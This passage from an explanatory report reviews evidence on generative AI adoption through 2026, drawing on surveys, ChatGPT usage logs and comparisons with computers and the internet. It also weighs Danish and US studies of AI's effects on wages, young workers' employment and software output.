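| Q2 2026 | 61.8% | 54.8% |

Overall use rose by one to four percentage points every quarter. With about 5,000 respondents each quarter, a difference of a point or two between quarterly rises could easily be chance. A reader couldn't tell from this table alone in which quarter AI passed a school exam or fooled the judges in a Turing test.

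Use at work rose as well. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 28.2% of employed adults in the third quarter of 2024 had used generative AI for work in the past week, rising to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of working hours saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2%.

A saving of 2.2% of working hours comes to about ten and a half minutes per worker in an eight-hour day, compared with just under eight minutes at 1.6%. These are averages over all workers, most of whom save nothing. If people who use AI work about as many hours as everyone else, the 39.2% who had used it that week saved 2.2 ÷ 0.392, or 5.6% of their hours, which is about 27 minutes a day.

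The same calculation for 2024 also gives about 27 minutes, so the growth in time saved seems to come almost entirely from new users, even though the models of 2026 were far better than those of 2024. One possible reason is that people who started later have jobs in which AI is less useful, which would pull the average down. Another is that the survey doesn't measure very large savings well. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the highest answer available is "more than 4 additional hours" a week, so someone whose saving grew from five hours to fifteen would give the same answer both times.

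All these savings are also guesses, because respondents have to imagine last week without AI, and few people know how long a report would have taken them. It is also unclear from the answers how workers used the time they saved. Bick and colleagues point out that workers whose employers don't know about the savings may take them as leisure.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes use at work as "widespread but shallow". The St. Louis Fed's column of the same title (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but at least half do so in only 40% of occupations and in fewer than 3% of individual job tasks. People who do very similar work therefore differ a good deal in whether they use AI, so access to a capable model can't fully explain who uses it.

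### Other surveys and other countries

Surveys show that AI use is growing, but their estimates of its level differ. The Washington Times (2026) reports that one in four American workers used generative AI on the job, based on a Federal Reserve survey from October 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey by Bick and colleagues that put the figure at about 41% a month later. It also gives an adoption rate of about 18% for firms at the end of the year. The gap between the two worker surveys is larger than the total growth in weekly work use since 2024, so changes within one survey are much more reliable than comparisons between surveys.

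Daily use seems to have grown particularly fast in 2025. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025) found that the share of Americans who used AI daily at work rose from 15% in April to 22% in August, mainly because people who hadn't used it before became daily users.

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) cites Humlum and Vestergaard's survey of ChatGPT use at work, which found that 27% of Danish workers in exposed occupations (those in which AI could help with many tasks) had used it by the end of 2023. That is a high share a year after ChatGPT's release, but the survey covered only eleven occupations, so the rate for all Danish workers was probably lower.

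A 2024 Europe-wide survey of working conditions asked workers about AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", which could include older decision-support software as well as chatbots. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared their answers with the share of companies using AI in the same industry and country. The correlation was 0.86 across 303 combinations of industry and country, which is good evidence that the answers reflected real differences in AI use.

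Europeans have taken up AI more slowly than Americans, and uptake varies widely between European countries. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues attribute an important share of these gaps to differences in the workforce and the mix of firms. They also find that use is closely linked to whether firms encourage it. Much the same models were available in Europe and the US, so this is another sign that a model's abilities only partly determine how many people use it.

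### Whether people notice AI

Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans how often they think they interact with AI of any kind. According to its *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 28% said at least several times a day in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. The share was 22% in February 2024, 27% that August, 31% in June 2025 and 36% in February 2026.

By this measure, AI was no more noticeable in 2024 than in 2022. But what people count as "AI" may have changed. Someone who included voice assistants or film recommendations in 2022 might have thought only of chatbots in 2024. The answers also depend on whether people recognise AI when they see it. In 2026, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did.

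Pew's newest survey, of 5,119 adults, included retired people, whom Bick and colleagues mostly leave out. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults use chatbots, compared with 33% who had ever used one in August 2024. The older question counted people who had tried a chatbot only once, so the true growth may be larger than 16 points. About a quarter of adults use a chatbot daily, including 34% of people in their thirties and forties but 7% of those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily*, 2026).

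Half of American adults still didn't use chatbots more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% worried about their personal information, and 45% didn't trust the answers to be accurate. Better models might lead some who worry about accuracy to start using chatbots, but they would have less effect on those who aren't interested. Two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

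Even chatbot users reported limited effects on their lives. Pew found that 61% of them thought chatbots helped their productivity at least a little, but 74% saw no effect on their happiness and 72% saw none on their relationships.

### What people asked ChatGPT

Surveys depend on people's memories, but chatbot companies have records of what people typed. The largest published analysis of such records is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). It covers the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when, by the researchers' estimate, about 10% of the world's adults used it. Software sorted a sample of conversations by topic and purpose, so the researchers didn't have to read private messages. The sample contained 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

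Three topics made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations: practical guidance, seeking information, and writing. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Messages about work also increased, but more slowly. These figures probably understate how much people use ChatGPT for work, because the analysis leaves out the versions that companies buy for their staff.

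Writing was the most common use at work, accounting for 40% of work messages in June 2025. National Review notes that in about two-thirds of writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to edit, criticise or translate text they supplied. Only 4.2% of all messages were about programming, but many programmers use specialised tools that these logs don't cover.

Many of the paper's co-authors work for OpenAI, so they have a stake in the results. *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), an economist's blog post, points out that this also gave them privileged access to the data. Outsiders can't check the classification against the original messages. Still, the survey by Bick and colleagues independently found that writing was the top use at work, which makes that result more credible. Logs are also limited as a way to study jobs, because a request to "make this paragraph clearer" could come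 from a nurse or a lawyer. Bick and colleagues found that classifications based on logs tend to put too many chats into generic activities like this.

OpenAI also reported that 100 million people used ChatGPT each week in 2023, more than 300 million by December 2024, 700 million in 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. If 700 million was about 10% of the world's adults, 1.2 billion would be about 17%. These are the company's own figures, and they count a person who asks one question a week the same as one who chats for hours.

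### Schoolwork, search, advice and companionship

Surveys and logs can show whether people use AI, how often and for what, but not how much it has changed their days, because that depends on what they would have done without it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash might otherwise have seen a doctor, typed the same words into a search engine, or ignored the rash.

Schoolwork has probably changed the most. *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 90% of British undergraduates used AI tools and nearly 88% used them in coursework. A survey in late 2023 found that 56% of American college students had used AI on assignments or exams, according to a headline cited in *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025). The surveys cover different countries, so the difference between them doesn't reliably measure growth.

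These surveys count students as users whether they asked for an explanation of a difficult term or handed in an essay that ChatGPT wrote. The logs suggest that a lot of people want explanations, since about 10% of all ChatGPT messages are requests for tutoring or teaching. Neither source measures whether students learn more or less as a result. But with 88% of students counted as users, a lecturer who sets a take-home essay has to assume that nearly everyone in the class may have had help, which wasn't true in 2022.

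Looking things up is the most widespread use of AI among adults in general. Pew found that 42% of American adults search for information with chatbots, including about half of those under 50. Even more, 60%, read AI summaries in ordinary search results. Only 49% use chatbots, so at least 11% of adults read AI-written answers without using a chatbot. They didn't have to start using a new tool, because search companies added the summaries to the results.

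AI has slightly changed how people look things up. They now often read a finished answer where they used to choose from a list of links. This may matter more for websites that lose visitors, or for readers who believe a wrong summary, than for how people spend their time. News habits have changed less so far, with 13% of adults getting news from chatbots.

Pew found that 20% of adults, or 42% of chatbot users, have asked a chatbot for medical advice. The same share of adults ask about diet and fitness. One in ten adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, rising to one in five among those under 30. Pew asked whether people *ever* do these things, so the figures include people who have done them only once. There is no matching figure from 2024, so we can't tell how much of this use is new since then.

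Pew's question doesn't distinguish between people who use a chatbot instead of searching the web for their symptoms and people who use one instead of going to a doctor. The first group has swapped one imperfect source for another, but if many of the 20% are in the second group, the effect on their health could be large, for better or worse.

Companionship gets far more attention than its share of users would suggest. Only 4% of American adults, about ten million people, use chatbots for it, and 3% use Character.ai, an app for talking to invented characters. Chatterji and colleagues likewise found that self-expression was a relatively small part of what people did with ChatGPT, though their data don't include dedicated companion apps. Some people may spend hours a day with a companion, while others try it once. For the heaviest users, this could be the largest of the four changes, but a survey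 that only counts users can't measure it.

### Comparison with the computer and the internet

Bick and colleagues matched their questions to those the government had asked about computers since 1984, allowing an unusually direct comparison. They count the years from when each technology first reached the mass market, which they date to the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT in 2022.

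About 20% of working-age Americans used a computer after three years, and computer use took 22 years to reach 70%. Internet use rose from 20% in the second year to 60% in the seventh. Generative AI use was at about 40% after two years (45% in the revised figures) and passed 60% after about three and a half years.

Most of generative AI's lead over computers came from use outside work. In 1984, 25% of workers used a computer for their job, close to the 27% who used generative AI for theirs in 2024. Outside work, the figures were 5% for computers and 34% for AI. On the revised data, AI has spread faster than computers at work too.

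The starting dates affect these results. Several popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make computer adoption look even slower. Bick and colleagues say they chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT, which is an odd method, but moving the dates by a few years wouldn't change the overall conclusion.

Cost is a more important difference. A family that wanted a computer in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, and early internet users needed a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT had a free version and ran on phones and computers that people already owned, so its quick spread depended on the two older technologies. People who bought a computer probably expected to use it a lot, but someone who tried a chatbot just out of curiosity could still answer "yes" to a survey. In late 2024, only about a quarter of the people who used generative AI used it every day.

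## Employment, wages and output since 2024

Two years after ChatGPT came out, Danish workers who used chatbots had seen no measurable change in their pay or hours. In the United States, payroll records show weaker employment among people in their early twenties whose jobs involve many tasks that AI can do. Economists disagree about how much of this weakness AI caused.

### Chatbot users in Denmark

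*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) draws on surveys of Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including teaching, accounting, software development and customer support. Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 people to each of two rounds, in late 2023 and late 2024, and about 25,000 gave complete answers each time. The agency could match every answer to official records, so the researchers knew each person's monthly earnings and hours worked through December 2024.

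Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users in the same occupation, by about 9% if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4% if it didn't. But they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so Humlum and Vestergaard compared how much each group's pay changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a user's monthly pay rose from 42,000 to 44,100 kroner and a non-user's from 40,000 to 42,000. The user earns 5% more throughout, but both got a 5% rise, so the estimated effect of the chatbot is zero.

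The real estimates were also close to zero. They ruled out average effects of more than 2% on earnings or hours. The result held even for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. Nearly 98% of users said chatbots hadn't affected their earnings.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, estimated average time savings of only 3%. The 2% limit from the newer estimates therefore does not rule out that workers received more than half of those savings as extra pay.

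The records also don't show changes that workers would have noticed. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks, and about 17% of users whose employers promoted chatbots had entirely new tasks. Roughly a third of the new AI-related work was checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Many teachers had to detect homework written by AI, and one in ten of the teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of chatbots.

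Chatbot users were also more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This is weak evidence that chatbots raised their pay, because people often change occupation to earn more, and most of the comparison group had stayed in the same occupation.

Humlum and Vestergaard then compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't. Total hours in the first group changed by at most 2% relative to the second, and the share of early-career workers changed by at most a third of a percentage point. Overall, that share had fallen by about 0.6 points from about 8%. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, chatbot adoption could explain at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, of the fall, which is less than a quarter of it.

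This design can't detect an effect that adopters and non-adopters share. If every employer stopped hiring juniors because it expected AI to replace them soon, the two groups would look alike and the estimate would be zero. The 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, which makes a large shared effect on total employment unlikely. A hiring freeze that affected only juniors would be harder to see in that figure.

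### The 19% gap among young Americans

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models and divided them into five groups.

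Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. If each set of jobs had started with 100 young workers, the exposed set would have ended with 89 and the other with 110. The study's headline figure of 19% is the difference of 21 workers divided by 110.

Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs fell because employers hired fewer of them, not because more were leaving or losing their jobs. Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline, and total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%. Workers aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs did about as well as others their age. Base pay grew at much the same rate in more and less exposed jobs.

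On the simpler measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The study's earlier headline figures, 13% and then 16%, came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so comparing the original 13% with the latest 19% exaggerates how fast the gap has grown.

Their best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic sorts conversations with its Claude model by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model's help. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but not in those where they mostly work with the model's help. A general slump in office work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

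Three other findings in the same paper weaken the case. First, the gap shrinks when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18% relative to the least exposed fifth without this adjustment, but by 9% with it, which is only marginally significant. The adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. It may also remove the effect of something else that happened to graduates, such as disrupted studies during the pandemic.

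Young people's employment in the exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, had also risen and fallen before ChatGPT. It rose by about 13 points in the first part of the pandemic and had lost that gain by November 2022. It has since fallen by about another 17 points, which the end of the pandemic boom cannot explain.

The most serious problem for a claim about 2024 is that the gap is much smaller in a national survey. From 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP sample but 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with an interval from −5.5 to +1.1 that includes zero. ADP's clients are larger than average, and some young people may have found similar work at firms outside the sample. The two sources show similar gaps, of 23 and 21 points, for professional, information and financial services. They differ mainly for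 education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weighted its 2024 survey.

Young people's prospects in white-collar industries therefore probably worsened by 2024. A similar decline across the whole American economy is much less certain, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused.

### Remote work, interest rates and slow hiring

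The main rival explanation is remote work, which makes new recruits harder to train and supervise, so firms may prefer experienced workers. Lambert and Schindler tested this in *The Broken Ladder* (2026), using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025.

AI and remote work affect largely the same jobs, so a study that looks only at AI may be measuring the effect of remote work. Software developers rank near the top in exposure to both and electricians near the bottom, and the rank correlation between the two exposure measures is 0.77. Taken separately, each measure predicts that by 2025 more exposed occupations gave a smaller share of new jobs to juniors, with a gap of about 5 percentage points for a two-standard-deviation difference in exposure. When Lambert and Schindler included both measures at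 once, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level indistinguishable from zero.

The joint comparison depends on jobs where AI exposure and remote work don't coincide. Bank tellers and receptionists do work that AI can do, but they can't easily do it from home, while family therapists can work from home but are less exposed to AI. If junior hiring fell mostly for therapists, that would point to remote work as the cause, and if it fell mostly for tellers and receptionists, that would point to AI.

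Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar adjustment, but their estimate for the most exposed young workers fell only from 18% to 15%. They also found the gap among jobs that people can't do from home. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with the ADP records, they still found that AI was associated with fewer junior hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler use online CVs and judge who is junior from the position and the person's work history, while the ADP records show each worker's age.

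The original studies also use different measures, since one counts young workers and the other looks at the junior share of new hires. If a firm keeps hiring ten juniors a year but raises its senior hires from ten to fifteen, the junior share falls from 50% to 40%. Lambert and Schindler's result is therefore less damaging to the payroll study than it first appears, but remote work remains a plausible cause of at least part of the decline.

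Timing gives the remote-work explanation some support. Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. Remote work was well established by then. The Federal Reserve had also begun raising interest rates, in March 2022, and economists at Google blamed higher rates for the decline, according to Fortune (2026).

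The interest-rate explanation has held up less well. High rates hit construction hard, but construction is barely exposed to AI. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates leaves the payroll estimate almost unchanged, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. But the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it could understate how much high rates hurt software firms and consultancies.

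A general slowdown in hiring is another possibility. Since 2022, American employers have hired and dismissed fewer people. That hurts anyone who needs a first job, most of all people entering graduate occupations, who start at 22 or later. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, treats low hiring as a major cause of graduates' difficulties in its *Class of 2026* series. But the payroll study finds a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, so the late start of graduate careers can't be the whole explanation.

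The table sets out what each design can and can't separate from AI.

| Study | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish users and non-users, and workplaces that do and don't encourage chatbots | No effect above 2% on earnings or hours by the end of 2024 | Can't detect effects that both groups share |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young Americans in more and less exposed jobs | 19% gap by June 2026 | Anything else that hit office jobs could look like AI |
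| Lambert and Schindler | Jobs that differ in exposure to AI and to remote work | Remote work predicts the fall in junior hiring better than AI | The two overlap heavily, and the data end in 2025 |

The Danish and American results can both be right because they cover different countries and periods, and a Danish workplace that encouraged chatbots in 2024 was using much weaker models than an American firm in 2026. But early-career employment in some exposed occupations had also fallen in Denmark by 2024, and it fell just as much at workplaces that didn't encourage chatbots as at those that did. That is a good reason to doubt that AI caused most of the early decline in either country, but it is weak evidence on what caused the further widening in the United States since then.

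### Graduates without jobs

Unemployment among recent American graduates has risen gradually. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, puts it at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. In June it was 5.7%, compared with 4.1% for all workers, according to New York Fed figures reported by OPB.

All workers may be the wrong comparison group for young graduates, because young people usually have higher unemployment. InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* compares people aged 22 to 27 with and without a degree. In June 2025, the unemployment rate was 4.6% for graduates and 7% for those without a degree, so graduates still had an advantage.

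EPI points out that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people both with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. It concludes that AI probably isn't driving the weakness. The rise in both groups suggests a common cause, such as slow hiring, but AI could still have added to the rise among graduates.

Unemployment can also rise only slightly even when there is a large gap in exposed jobs. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now manages a shop counts as employed, and one who has gone back to university isn't in the labour force.

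### How many firms use AI

The Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they use AI. In September 2023, 3.7% said they did, according to Employ America, a research group. By the end of 2025, the rate was about 18%, the figure Allen gives.

Part of that rise comes from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025 the question covered AI used in producing goods or services, and since then it has covered AI used in any business function. A bakery that writes its job adverts with ChatGPT could fairly have answered "no" to the old question and "yes" to the new one. The two figures therefore aren't directly comparable, and only changes within each version of the question are reliable.

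The survey also counts every firm equally, whatever its size. Most firms are tiny, so the share of workers using AI could be much higher than the share of firms using it. Many workers also use AI without help from their employer. In Denmark, about 41% of workers in exposed occupations had used a chatbot at work even when their employer neither encouraged it nor provided tools or training.

Employ America cites the 3.7% in arguing that AI isn't responsible for graduates' problems, which began before ChatGPT. The old question missed a lot of informal use, but firms decide whom to hire, and few of them could have reorganised around AI by 2023. The argument is convincing for the first year of the decline but weaker for 2025 and 2026, when far more firms were using AI. A follow-up to the payroll study this February widened the estimate of when AI began to have a meaningful effect from 2022 to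 anywhere between 2022 and 2024, Good Morning America reported.

### More code, but not much more software

Programming is the best place to look for an effect on output, because developers took up AI early and leave detailed records. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. This estimate measures AI use rather than extra output, since developers might have written the same functions by hand.

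In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how AI tools changed the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Using data on when each developer used AI tools, they compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who hadn't yet, before and after adoption (a matched event study). Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work in conversation with the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

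Releases of finished software rose by only about 30%. New apps became somewhat more common in four large app marketplaces, but total app use didn't increase.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the parts of the job that still depend on people, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As a simplified illustration, let A be the work AI does and H the work people do, both starting at 1 and equally important:

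output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of AI work would raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the 24% is close to the 30% that the study found for releases.

Matching can't remove every other cause. A developer may start using an agent because she is about to begin a big project, and her commits would then have risen anyway. Agents may also save their work in smaller steps than people do, which would raise the number of commits without adding any code. Either problem would make the 180% figure too high. The smaller figure for releases is closer to what customers receive.

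Even a large gain in programming would be hard to detect in national statistics, because programmers are a small part of the workforce. The United States economy grew by 2.8% in 2024, after 2.9% in 2023, so growth did not visibly accelerate. Labour productivity, or output per hour, rose by more than 2% in 2024, but it had fallen in 2022, and swings of that size were common long before chatbots.

The time AI saved at work rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of all hours by mid-2026. If workers had turned all the extra time into output, productivity would have grown roughly a third of a percentage point faster each year. That is several times Acemoglu's estimate, but still too small to distinguish from the usual swings in productivity growth.

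AI can also raise GDP without raising productivity. A new data centre counts as investment while it is being built, before anyone uses it. A strong growth figure for 2025 or 2026 would therefore need a breakdown before it could count as evidence that AI had made people's work more productive.

### What a worker or a shopper could have noticed

By the end of 2024, most employees would have seen no change in their pay, hours or job security that they could trace to AI. Teachers' daily work had changed, though their pay had not, and some freelancers had lost income. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform where writing jobs fell by 2% within four months of ChatGPT's release and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%, or about $100 for a writer who had been making $2,000. Freelancers were affected early because clients could stop hiring them from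 one week to the next, without dismissing employees or reorganizing a department.

Graduates looking for office jobs in late 2024 may have found fewer openings, but they could not tell whether AI, remote work or a slow market was responsible, and economists with millions of payroll records still disagree about the cause.

By late 2026, the change in young people's employment was large enough to notice within a single department. At the average rates in the payroll study, an employer with 20 analysts aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 would have had about 18 in June 2026. An employer with 20 workers of the same age in jobs less exposed to AI would have had 22. Colleagues in their forties would probably have noticed fewer new hires but little change in their own position.

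AI's effect was even harder for shoppers to notice. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so if companies had cut prices to reflect every hour AI saved their workers, prices would have been about 0.9% lower in late 2024 than without AI, and 1.2% lower in mid-2026. A few months of ordinary inflation would have hidden either reduction. Companies probably passed on much less, since workers spent some of the saved time on other things. Someone browsing an app store in 2026 might have noticed more new apps than before, though people weren't spending any more time using them.
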